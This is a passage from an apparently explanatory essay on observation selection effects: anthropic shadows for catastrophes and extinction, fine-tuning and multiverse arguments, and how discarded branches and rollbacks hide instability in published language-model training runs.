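The shadow also depends on a narrow reference class, containing only observers whose planets have histories as long as ours. Suppose instead that one person lives in each period on every planet until an eruption ends life there, and that the class includes all of them. If P is 1/2, nearly all of these people live in the first few periods. Someone in the eleventh period therefore has evidence of about 31 to 1 that P is 1/11, however many planets there are. That is weaker than 281 to 1, but it still outweighs the 3.9 to 1 on the other side. The narrow class is less artificial for the distant past, since Earth had no observers when the dinosaurs died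 out. Even then, the class has to exclude any observers elsewhere who evolved sooner.

Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's record and estimates P in the ordinary way. Jack can know everything about Earth that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more probable at one value of P than at another, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas's argument does not rely on self-indication, but it does need the principle that people who know who they are should expect an event in line with its known chance, regardless of how many observers it would create. We reason this way about coin tosses, but some versions of self-sampling break the rule when the outcome of a toss affects how many people will exist.

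Jill's example is convincing for two planets but less so for billions. She studies Earth because it is next door, so she would have studied it even if everyone there had died. If she had searched a billion planets for one with inhabitants, she would probably have found one even if P were high, so she could infer little about P from its survival. Whitmire and Carter's disagreement about the origin of life turns on the same question, whether Jack is more like Jill studying her neighbour or Jill searching for an inhabited planet. Anyone who sided with Carter on the origin of life has a reason to accept some shadow for catastrophes too, at least when the risk is the same everywhere.

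When the risk varies from planet to planet, the inhabitants of an old planet can infer, on either view, that theirs is safer than most. Suppose everyone knows that P is 1/2 on half of the planets and 1/11 on the rest. After eleven periods, 0.14 per cent of the dangerous planets and 39 per cent of the safer ones still have life, so a survivor can be almost sure that she lives on a safer one. The shadow can still hide how dangerous planets are in general.

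Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but concludes that Earth will probably stay habitable for at least millions of years. He estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred. He worries more that a catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action could trigger it. That worry is much less justified if survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare.

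### What Earth's late formation shows

Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, is the best candidate for a risk that is the same everywhere. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or find traces of it afterwards. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not set it off, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years and Earth and the Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that any observer would have to find that Earth had survived, because otherwise there would be nobody to observe it.

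Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that objection and look for evidence that it doesn't affect. For some disasters, such as a planet collapsing into a black hole, they can use the neighbouring planets. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed this way in the past 4.6 billion years, and people would probably still have been here to notice if one of Earth's neighbours had. Vacuum decay would have destroyed the observers too, so for that risk Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when Earth formed.

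Suppose that decay destroys any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts until time t is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find follow the distribution

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The formula doesn't include the time observers take to evolve after their planet forms. That wait lowers every planet's chance of producing observers by the same factor, whether the planet formed early or late, so nobody needs to know how long it usually takes.

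If τ is short, most observers live on planets that formed early. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed two billion years before Earth would be about 7.4 times as likely as Earth to last until it had observers. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom use a simulation of planet formation for f(t) and find that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed so late. The lower limit on τ is 1.6 billion years at 99 per cent confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

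They also use this limit on the natural rate to bound the risk from accelerators. Dangerous collisions, if there are any, happen at least a thousand times as often in nature as in accelerators, so a natural rate below one per billion years puts the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

Their method divides by the chance of survival and then learns from a detail of the surviving case, as Kipping does with the date when life began. The method depends on the model of planet formation, and they think its assumptions could change the results by about 20 per cent. Thomas considers these steps unnecessary. This region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, and if that counts as evidence, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. Even for the hazard where the case for the shadow is strongest, the two approaches differ by less than a factor of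 two.

### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply similar reasoning to all natural risks at once, including those nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Surviving for 200,000 years would be about a million times less likely at a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year than at 1 in 100 million, and about ten times less likely at 1 in 87,000. They therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit and 1 in 87,000 as a probable one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

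They then consider the objection that a species needs time to develop science before it can ask this question, so anyone who asks may find a long past however high the risk. To test this, they divide by the chance that the species survives until it has observers, and try several assumptions about how long that takes.

Suppose first that it depends on a single lucky event, such as a mutation that makes language possible. If the event is extremely improbable, the likelihood changes from e^(−μt) to

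(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

The extra factor weakens the evidence only a little. The almost certain limit on the yearly risk rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the probable one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The change is small because, if extinction were frequent, the few species that produced observers would have done so unusually early. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 per year and the lucky event normally took a million years, the successful species would have needed only about 1,000 years on average, and their scientists would find a past much shorter than 200,000 years.

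The evidence disappears completely only if observers always take a fixed time to emerge and have only just emerged. If τ now stands for that time, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)), which equals 1 for every μ when t = τ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who believes humanity survived against those odds must also believe that developing science within the first 10,000 years was even less likely. The pace of development doesn't seem to have been fixed, because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

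This seems to be the most serious weakness of the anthropic shadow, and it doesn't depend on Thomas's view of sampling. A high risk makes long histories rare even among observers, unless something prevents observers from emerging early. Thomas goes further and says that no correction is needed. People know that their species lasted long enough to produce observers and that it has lasted until now. If both facts count as evidence, the likelihood is again proportional to e^(−μt), even when the time is fixed.

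Other species provide a check, because most of them could have died out and people would still be here to study the question. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species has an extinction risk of at most about 1.8 in a million per year, far below the upper limit that almost certainly holds for humans. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Eighteen mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

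The check also casts doubt on Ćirković's choice of example. If people had only a one in ten chance of surviving Toba, many other large animals should have nearly gone extinct at about the same time. But most of the great apes show no sign of a collapse in numbers, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. Human communities in South Africa also thrived before and after the eruption.

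None of this limits the risk from hazards that earlier humans didn't face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit they give for the yearly risk from all natural causes combined.

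### Running the same planet again

Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated an experiment that nobody can run on Earth. Earth's temperature has stayed suitable for life for three or four billion years, even though the Sun's heat increased by about 30 per cent and the climate could have frozen in as little as a million years. Most researchers credit a natural thermostat that corrects any warming or cooling. Another explanation is that Earth was lucky, and observers could only have found themselves on a lucky planet.

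Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets, each with a random set of climate feedbacks. These feedbacks determined how fast the planet tended to warm or cool at each temperature, and they were as likely to push the climate away from a stable state as towards one. Each planet's climate also had a slow drift, as it would if its star grew brighter. He ran each planet 100 times, starting each run at a random temperature and adding random shocks, such as asteroid strikes and eruptions. A run had on average about 12,000 small shocks, 220 medium ones and two or three large ones, which typically changed the temperature by about 32 degrees. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10 and 60 degrees Celsius for three billion years.

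Of the ten million runs, 1.45 per cent succeeded. The table compares the simulation with two extreme cases that have the same overall success rate. In the first, every planet has the same chance of success on every run. In the second, each planet's feedbacks determine beforehand whether it succeeds.

| | Planets that succeed on their first run | Planets that succeed at least once in 100 runs | Chance that a first-run success succeeds again |
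|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | about 1,450 | about 77,000 | 1.45% |
| Simulation | more than 1,400 | 8,710 | 39% |
| Feedbacks alone | about 1,450 | 1,450 | 100% |

The first column is almost the same in all three rows. If each planet ran only once, even a complete list of which planets succeeded and which failed would not distinguish luck from stability. People on Earth have seen just one run of one planet. Luck and stability can be distinguished only by running the same planet again with different shocks.

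Both luck and stability mattered in the simulation. Only one planet succeeded in all 100 runs. Of the roughly 8,700 that succeeded at least once, about 8,000 succeeded fewer than 50 times and about 4,500 fewer than 10 times, according to the University of Southampton (2020), where Tyrrell works. In a smaller test with 1,000 planets and two runs each, 15 planets succeeded in the first run and 10 in the second, but only 6 in both.

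The planets that succeeded at least once did so in about 17 runs out of 100 on average. But those that succeeded on their first run had an average chance of 39 per cent of succeeding on another, because stable planets are more likely to be in that group. Tyrrell considers this second group the right comparison for Earth, which succeeded on its only run. Its 39 per cent chance is 27 times the average for all planets, so on that comparison Earth's survival is strong evidence that its climate is more stable than most. A planet like Earth would still have failed more often than not if it had faced different shocks over the same three billion years.

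The figure of 39 per cent depends on the mixture of planets that Tyrrell invented. If physical laws make most climates more stable than he assumed, Earth needed less luck. He changed the assumptions in 37 ways. The overall success rate varied greatly, but the result always fell between what luck alone and feedbacks alone would produce. The closest natural equivalent to rerunning Earth's history would be another planet that began in almost the same state, and Tyrrell expects most of the apparent Earth twins that astronomers discover to be uninhabitable.

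## Whether a life-permitting universe is evidence of many universes

Tyrrell could rerun a simulated planet with different shocks, but nobody can rerun the universe, and people have observed only one. Several of its physical constants seem to have values that life depends on. Some people conclude that a designer chose those values. Others conclude that there are many universes with different values, so that at least one was likely to suit life. Their problem is the reverse of the one in astrobiology, where astronomers know that there are many planets but not how often a planet produces life. People who argue for many universes assume that a universe is unlikely to permit life, and try to infer how many universes there are.

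A constant is fine-tuned for life if life is possible only when its value falls in a small part of the range it might have had. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (Landsman, 2015) gives the example of Q, which measures how uneven the early universe was and has a value of about 0.00001. If Q had been less than a tenth of that, matter would not have gathered into galaxies, and there would be no stars or planets. If it had been more than ten times as large, matter would have collapsed into black holes instead of forming stars.

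The life-permitting range therefore runs from about 0.000001 to 0.0001, but the probability that Q falls within it depends on the prior. If every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the probability would be about 1 in 10,000. If every power of ten from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 were equally likely, it would be 1 in 10. For a constant with no upper limit, all values cannot be treated as equally likely because, as Barnes (2017) notes in *Testing the Multiverse*, the probabilities would not add up to one. Landsman doubts that fine-tuning needs any explanation, since life may have adapted to the universe it arose in. Those who disagree about filters mostly assume that the chance is small and argue about what follows.

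*The fine tuning argument against the multiverse* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that design and many universes could both be true. Critics of each inference have appealed to how people came to observe this universe.

### Sober's objection and the firing squad

In 2003 the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to the design argument on the grounds that any observer would find constants that permit life, whether a designer chose them or they arose by chance. On his view, this observation has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses and so favours neither, just as a catch from Eddington's net gives no evidence about small fish.

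John Leslie's firing squad example is the usual test of this objection. A prisoner faces a row of trained marksmen, they all fire, and he finds himself still alive. He could not have found himself dead, so by Sober's reasoning he has no evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. Bradley (2009) adds in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that the prisoner would also have no evidence that the guns had jammed or held blanks. Sober at first accepted this consequence, which Bradley finds highly implausible.

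Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, changes the example in a way that makes Sober's view harder to accept. The prisoner is blindfolded and hears nothing, but knows that one of two squads, one with two marksmen and the other with a thousand, has just fired at him. On Sober's view, his survival doesn't help him tell which squad it was. But if each marksman independently misses one time in ten, the chance of surviving is 1 in 100 with the small squad and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with the large one, so he should be nearly certain that he faced the small squad.

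Jonathan Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) attributes the mistake to confusion about what counts as background knowledge. As Palonen explains the point, the prisoner knows in advance that *if* he observes anything afterwards, he will observe that he survived, but he doesn't know that he will observe anything. Similarly, Eddington's net guarantees only that any fish it catches will be large, not that it will catch any.

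The general formula reveals the same error. Let p be the chance that a universe permits life, which corresponds to S in the formula. Sober divides by p but leaves out the term in square brackets, the chance that there is anything to observe, which cancels the division when there is only one universe. The likelihood of life-permitting constants under chance is therefore p. If a designer would certainly have made a universe with life, the evidence favours design by a factor of 1/p. That factor could be very large, but it depends on what a designer would want, and the prior for design may be very low.

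By 2009, as Bradley notes, Sober had changed his mind about the firing squad, but he did not change it about the universe. Being alive before the shots did not guarantee that the prisoner would be alive after them, so his survival can be evidence about what the marksmen did. The constants, however, do not change, so if they permitted life when observers first existed, they were certain to permit it later. According to a forum post, *Does probability refute evolution?*, Sober still makes the objection to the fine-tuning argument in his later book *The Design Argument*.

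It isn't clear why this difference in timing should matter. Suppose a machine tosses a coin twenty times and creates a person only if every toss lands heads. Its builder may or may not have rigged the coin. The person it creates did not exist before the tosses, but when she learns how the machine works, she has good reason to suspect rigging, because a fair coin would lead to her creation only about one time in a million. Bostrom's version of self-sampling leads to the same conclusion.

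Weisberg later raised a separate objection to the design argument. People knew that life exists long before physicists discovered fine-tuning, the fact that the life-permitting range is narrow. Weisberg argued that this discovery adds nothing to the case for design unless a designer would prefer a fine-tuned universe. The philosopher Roger White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that the assumptions Weisberg already grants are enough to make fine-tuning relevant.

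Learning that few values of the physical constants allow life could be evidence of design, as an invented example shows. Suppose the laws of physics are equally likely to be lenient, allowing life for half of all values of the constants, or strict, allowing it for one in a million. Suppose also that a designer would ensure life under either kind of law. Then about two in a million of the universes that have life by chance have strict laws, compared with half of the designed ones. Discovering that the laws are strict therefore favours design by 250,000 to 1, though the figure would be lower if the designer preferred lenient laws. *Weisberg on design* (2012) likewise argues that a life-sustaining universe supports design, but only given fine-tuning.

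### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who is asked to bet on whether the dice have already been rolled many times that night. Before betting, the gambler waits for the next roll, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six is due because none has come up for a while. Both are mistakes because the chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36, however many other rolls there have been.

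Hacking aimed his charge at the physicist John Wheeler's theory that the universe oscillates, with one universe following another. Philip Goff's *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* credits White with extending the charge to every kind of multiverse. White's *Fine-tuning and multiple universes* (2000) calls our universe α and supposes that chance sets its constants independently of any other universe. The probability that α permits life is then the same whether α is the only universe or one of a trillion.

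The disagreement turns on the same two probabilities that divided Whitmire and Carter over life on Earth. With N universes,

P(some universe permits life) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P(this universe permits life) = p

If each universe has an independent chance p of permitting life, and p is one in a million, then the probability that at least one of a million universes permits life is about 0.63. "Some universe permits life" therefore favours a million universes over one by about 632,000 to 1. This ratio can never exceed 1/p, however many universes are compared with one. "This universe permits life" favours neither hypothesis, because its probability is p regardless of how many universes there are.

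Our universe permits life, so some universe does. White argues that we still can't use the weaker statement as evidence. He imagines waking up sick and hearing someone suggest that Adam got drunk last night. If he knew only that somebody was sick, that might support the suggestion. But he knows that he himself is sick, which has nothing to do with Adam.

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Landsman quotes, compares the multiverse to a clothes shop with such a large stock that nobody is surprised to find a suit that fits. The comparison works if customers can look through the racks, but if the shop hands each customer one suit at random, a larger stock doesn't make a good fit any more likely.

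### How the observer came to see this roll

Leslie replied to Hacking in 1988 that people observing the universe are more like someone who will be called into the room only after a double six than like the gambler who came upon the dice. P. J. McGrath made a similar reply the same year, using the example of a sleeper. Bradley presents several such cases together. In each, somebody rolls the dice either once or a million times, and you see a double six without knowing how many rolls there are.

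| Case | How you come to see the double six | Probability with one roll | Probability with a million rolls | Ratio in favour of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | You walk in just before a roll | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1 |
| McGrath | You are asleep, and someone wakes you only if a double six comes up | 1/36 | almost 1 | 36 |
| White | You have your own partner, who wakes you only by rolling a double six | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1 |
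| Bradley | As in White's case, but you take part only if your partner's roll is among those that take place | 1 in 36 million | 1/36 | 1,000,000 |

In all four cases you know that this particular roll was a double six. McGrath's sleeper reasons correctly with this specific evidence, so it can't be what makes Hacking's gambler wrong. Bradley concludes that the selection process makes the difference.

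Bradley illustrates this with an urn that contains one ball or two, depending on a coin toss. Each ball is equally likely to be big or small. If the urn has a small hole that lets out only small balls, the probability that one comes out is 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so a small ball is evidence that there are two. If the hole is large and lets out a ball of either size at random, the probability that the ball is small is 1/2 in both cases, so a small ball isn't evidence about the number. Bradley thinks the universe is like the urn with the small hole, because people can observe only universes that permit life.

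Bradley mentions an exception to his rule in a note. Suppose someone takes one ball at random and shows it to you only if it is small. This process favours small balls, but the probability that you see one is still 1/2 however many balls there are. Bradley thinks it implausible that people came to observe the universe in such a strange way. Yet it is very close to White's view that each of us was tied to one universe and would have observed nothing if that universe had been lifeless.

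White accepts that McGrath's sleeper has evidence of many rolls, but says this is only because any double six would have woken him. The same would be true of us only if we were more likely to exist if there were other universes, and White sees no reason to think we were. Even if another universe had the right constants, or were an exact copy of ours, the people in it would not be us.

Bradley replies that it is enough that we could have existed in another universe, even if nothing guaranteed it, because each further universe then adds a little to our chance of existing at all. Some philosophers hold that a person could not have had different parents, but Neil Manson and Michael Thrush (2003) answered that the person's parents and earlier ancestors might have existed in another universe too.

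Bradley argues that White's conclusion doesn't follow even if each person could exist in only one universe, as in the last case in the table. If you could exist only in α, then α had to exist for you to exist, and a particular universe is more likely to exist if there are more universes. The resulting ratio is a million to one. Fine-tuning doesn't affect the ratio in this case, because it depends on the number of rolls and not on the chance of a double six.

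White's verdict therefore assumes both that your existence depends on one particular universe and that this universe would exist even if it were the only one. The equivalent assumptions hold for sleepers with partners, because the experimenter recruited them before anyone rolled. It is hard to see what would have assigned you to a universe in advance in this way.

Manson and Thrush also objected that White's defenders don't reason like this about planets. The existence of other planets didn't make Earth any more likely to suit life, yet few people find it puzzling that one planet among so many suits life. Palonen replies that treating the evidence as "some planet is like this" would undermine astronomy, because if there were infinitely many planets, even a very bad theory of how they form would predict one like Earth somewhere. He adds that astronomers can see other planets but not other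 universes.

His first reply shows that "some planet" can't be the right evidence for every question, but Manson and Thrush need it to be right only for features that observers require. His other reply doesn't settle the matter, since people on a permanently clouded planet would still have to decide whether its suitability was evidence of other planets.

Palonen also offers a derivation in White's favour. Our universe might be any of the N, so he adds up the probabilities over its possible positions and gets p. But he starts by assuming that our universe has probability p of permitting life, which White's opponents deny. He also considers the case where people would have observed whichever universe permitted life. The probability that exactly one universe permits life is then Np(1 − p)^(N−1), which grows with N as long as p is small.

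### What the rules for self-location imply

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, argue that the weakness in White's argument is its use of the name α. Suppose there are two universes, labelled "One" and "Two" on the outside, where nobody inside can read the labels. Each has an independent chance p of containing life. Let β be the name of Universe One if it has life, and of Universe Two otherwise. Whichever universe β turns out to be, its physical chance of life was p. But the probability that β has life is 1 − (1 − p)², because β names a universe with life if there is one. People chose the name α from inside a universe with life, so they can't simply assume that the probability that α has life is p.

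They agree with White that the evidence can't just be "somebody observes this" either, because then almost any experience would be overwhelming evidence for many universes. They imagine someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes, and that otherwise there is only one. She then reads a 410-page book of random letters. Any given universe is very unlikely to contain a reader of exactly that book, so such a reader is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely to exist somewhere if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. If her evidence were only that somebody read it, she should be almost certain of the multiverse. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom raises the related problem of how to test a theory that implies every possible observation is made by someone.

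Self-sampling avoids this result. A multiverse contains more readers of that book but also more people who have read something else, so the share of people who have read it stays about the same.

Isaacs and colleagues compare the rules by imagining that there is either one universe or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, with at most one person inside. You find yourself in a black room. The table shows how strongly this favours four universes over one, first when every room has an occupant and then when only one in ten does. The bottom row adds White's view.

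| Rule | Every universe has an observer | One in ten has an observer | Factor for N universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 | 3.4 | [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 | N |
| Evidence is only that somebody sees a black room | 2.7 | 3.85 | [1 − (1 − pq)^N] / (pq) |
| White: this universe permits life | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that an occupied room is black. Under self-sampling, life is evidence of many universes if it was unlikely in any single one, but ordinary experience is not. Most advocates of the multiverse have this argument in mind. Self-indication supports many universes just as strongly if every universe has life, so its support doesn't come from fine-tuning, as White complained in a 2003 postscript. He also wrote that stricter fine-tuning should weaken the self-indication argument, but Isaacs and colleagues show that this is a mistake, because a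 lower p reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor whether there is one universe or many.

Palonen rejects self-sampling because he thinks it can produce probabilities greater than one. In his example, a coin toss creates two people with black beards and two with red beards if it lands heads, and ten people with black beards if it lands tails. He calculates a probability of 7/4 that one's beard is black. This seems to be his own error, because he gives each hypothesis the weight of one black-bearded person instead of adding up the weights of all of them, which gives 3/4.

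Isaacs and colleagues also prove that many other rules lead to the same conclusion. Suppose each universe has a 1/10 chance of having observers. The chance that exactly one universe has observers is 0.10 if there is only one universe, and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. The observers have the same evidence in both cases, which differ only in whether there is also an empty universe. If an empty universe makes no difference to what their evidence supports, the fact that they are alive must favour two universes by at least 1.8 to 1.

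The same reasoning works for any number of universes below 1/p. A further theorem removes that limit by adding an assumption, roughly that if every universe had observers, their evidence would not favour a single universe.

Anyone who keeps White's verdict has to say that the empty universe makes a difference. When exactly one universe is inhabited, his view favours the hypothesis without the extra empty one by 2 to 1, because one's own universe could have been the empty one. That is right for a sleeper who knew beforehand that she had a partner. But the theorem's assumption seems more natural for people who would never have existed without a life-permitting universe.

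But the theorems idealise by assuming that universes are independent and that each has the same chance of life no matter how many there are. Isaacs and colleagues mention a possible exception, a God who wants at least one universe with life but doesn't care how many there are. A single universe would then be more likely to have life than a typical member of a large collection.

Goff defends White using the multiverse theory that physicists discuss most, which combines string theory with eternal inflation, a process in which new universes keep forming. He argues that in this theory our universe could have ended up with different constants. That supports White's claim that our universe had only a small chance of permitting life, but it doesn't show that we couldn't have existed in any other universe.

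*Against Self-Location* (2024) is sceptical of both sides. It argues that when people know what the whole world contains and are unsure only where they are in it, rationality doesn't require them to assign any particular probabilities to their possible locations. If so, none of the rows in the table is rationally required, and some arguments about multiverses lose their basis.

### Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant

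The best-known success of this kind of reasoning concerns the cosmological constant, which acts as an energy of empty space. A positive value makes the expansion of the universe speed up. According to Landsman, quantum theory suggests a value about 55 orders of magnitude larger than the accepted one, and some physicists put the gap at 120. In the 1980s nobody had detected the constant, and many physicists expected some undiscovered principle to make it exactly zero.

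In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing life. Gravity can gather matter into galaxies only while matter is dense enough to overcome the constant's effect. Matter thins out as space expands but the constant does not, so the larger the constant, the earlier new galaxies stop forming. Astronomers had observed quasars from a time when distances were less than a fifth of what they are now and matter was about 160 times as dense. Weinberg calculated that the constant's energy density could be several hundred times the present density of matter and still let galaxies form by then.

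The upper limit alone gave astronomers no reason to expect a nonzero constant, since zero also satisfies it. But if the constant varies at random from one universe to another, most observers should find a value not very far below the limit. Weinberg noted that counts of galaxies might already rule out values within a factor of ten or a hundred of the limit. He concluded that, in that case, the need for observers would not explain why the constant is so small.

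In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The cosmological constant they inferred is a little over twice the present density of matter, or about 1/200 of Weinberg's limit. If all values below the limit were equally likely and led to equal numbers of observers, only about one observer in 200 would find a constant that small. But a larger constant leaves fewer galaxies, so the selection probability falls gradually as the constant rises. Weinberg, Hugo Martel and Paul Shapiro therefore weighted each value by the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. They found that between 5 and 12 per cent of observers would measure a constant as small as ours, which makes our value unremarkable for a random draw and the prediction far better than one that misses by 55 orders of magnitude.

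The measurement counts against a principle that makes the constant exactly zero, and it fits the idea that the constant could have taken a wide range of values without regard to life. Its support for many universes is much less clear. Observers in a single universe whose constant was set by chance would expect the same range of values as observers in one of many, because the weighted distribution doesn't depend on N, the number of universes. N affects only the chance that anyone exists to measure the constant. If values up to 10⁵⁵ times the observed one were equally likely, that chance would be less than one in 10⁵⁰ for a single universe. Whether this favours many universes depends on whether the evidence is that "this universe" permits life or that "some universe" does, and the measurement doesn't settle that dispute.

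Weinberg's limit is also derived with the other constants, including Q, held fixed. If Q were ten times as large, galaxies could form when distances were a tenth as great and matter was a thousand times as dense, so the limit on the cosmological constant would be a thousand times higher. If Q varies between universes as well, many observers might live in universes with a far larger cosmological constant than ours. How typical our cosmological constant is would then depend on how often each value of Q occurs, which nobody knows.

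## Which AI training runs become visible

The reader of a laboratory's announcement would exist whether or not the training run had succeeded, so she can set aside the dispute about universes, but she still has to work out which runs she would never have heard about. Developing a large language model takes months, and the developers discard something at every stage. They try many recipes on small models and keep one. When the main run goes wrong, they return to an earlier checkpoint. They pick one version of the model to develop further, then decide whether to release it and how much to publish.

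Most developers publish little about their training runs, so the best evidence comes from unusually open teams. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and releases 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. But teams willing to publish their failures may not be representative of the rest.

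### Small runs that choose the recipe

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters over trillions of words and parts of words so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. A full-scale pretraining run costs too much to repeat, so engineers settle the main choices beforehand by testing them on much smaller models.

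One of these choices is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. The K2 team trained small models of three widths, with two batch sizes for each width and nine learning rates (which set the size of each update) for each combination. From these 54 runs, the team compared only the best of the nine for each width and batch size. The smaller batch gave a lower training loss at all three widths, by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text held back from training, its advantage was at most 1.1 per cent, and at one width the larger batch did slightly better. The team then halved the batch size it had planned for its largest model, a decision based on 54 runs that most readers of the final recipe would never hear about.

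Developers can also use small runs to find and remove problems before a large run starts. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta left out parts of a well-known text collection, mostly because those parts had made training a 1.3-billion-parameter model less stable. Someone who used the large run to judge the risk of training on the whole collection would be relying on a run that left out the riskiest text.

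### How one run becomes a chain of segments

OPT-175B trained on 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. Meta AI released the full logbook. Drawing on it, the researcher Glenn Lockwood calculates that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

Restarts after a hardware failure reveal little about the training method, because a chip can break however well the model is learning. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) estimates that if one machine fails about once a year, a job that needs 16,000 of them will fail about 44 times a day. He describes the training of the two-billion-parameter AuroraGPT model at Argonne National Laboratory, where he works, as "one continuous run", although automatic restarts kept it going.

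Restarts after learning failures are more informative. When the loss of OPT-175B began to climb, Zhang and colleagues returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, so nobody could have written the final learning-rate schedule in advance. They looked for checkpoints after which the signals inside the network shrank instead of growing without limit. What happened after a checkpoint therefore affected whether it became part of the finished run. They also tried a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into updates, and went back to the old one when progress stalled.

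Some recent teams have measured how much they discard. *K2-V2* (2025) joins the surviving segments of an earlier model's training run end to end and calls the result the "clean" run. The K2 team's software returned to a checkpoint only if the loss stayed high for a whole window of steps and peaked above a second, higher threshold. Narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, therefore stayed in the record. In the general formula, s was close to 1 for a narrow spike and close to 0 for a wide one, so the clean curve is a poor guide to how often wide spikes occurred.

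The K2-Horizon team counted spikes both on the path that led to each final model and on the branches it abandoned. The largest model has two rows in the table because the team changed the mix of training text partway through. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

| Model, by number of parameters | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share on abandoned branches | Rollbacks |
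|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

For the largest model, 222 of 376 spikes (59 per cent) happened on branches that the team discarded. Its first phase looks about as unstable as the 7-billion-parameter model's run if only the final path is counted, with 40 spikes per 100,000 steps compared with 37. Including the discarded branches raises the rates to 127 for the largest model and 46 for the smaller one. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a spike that recurs when the team replays the same steps counts again each time.

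Some loss spikes recurred many times. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. The run got past the spike only after the team went back to step 196,000. It spiked again about a thousand steps later, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000, which worked.

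These attempts were far from independent, and the team was going to keep trying until one worked, so the successful path alone shows very little about how dangerous that stretch was.

The model's state seems to have caused the spike more than any particular piece of text did, since the same steps passed without a spike after the deeper rollback. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) supports this, reporting that going back and skipping the batch of text that had coincided with a spike did not prevent further spikes. A rollback may therefore remove a spike from the record without removing the instability that caused it.

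Teams don't always roll back a run when the loss spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular spikes that developers traced to duplicated text. The duplicates were hard to remove, and the developers carried on training with them. Their loss curve still shows the spikes. A smoother curve from another team could come from a less stable run with more rollbacks.

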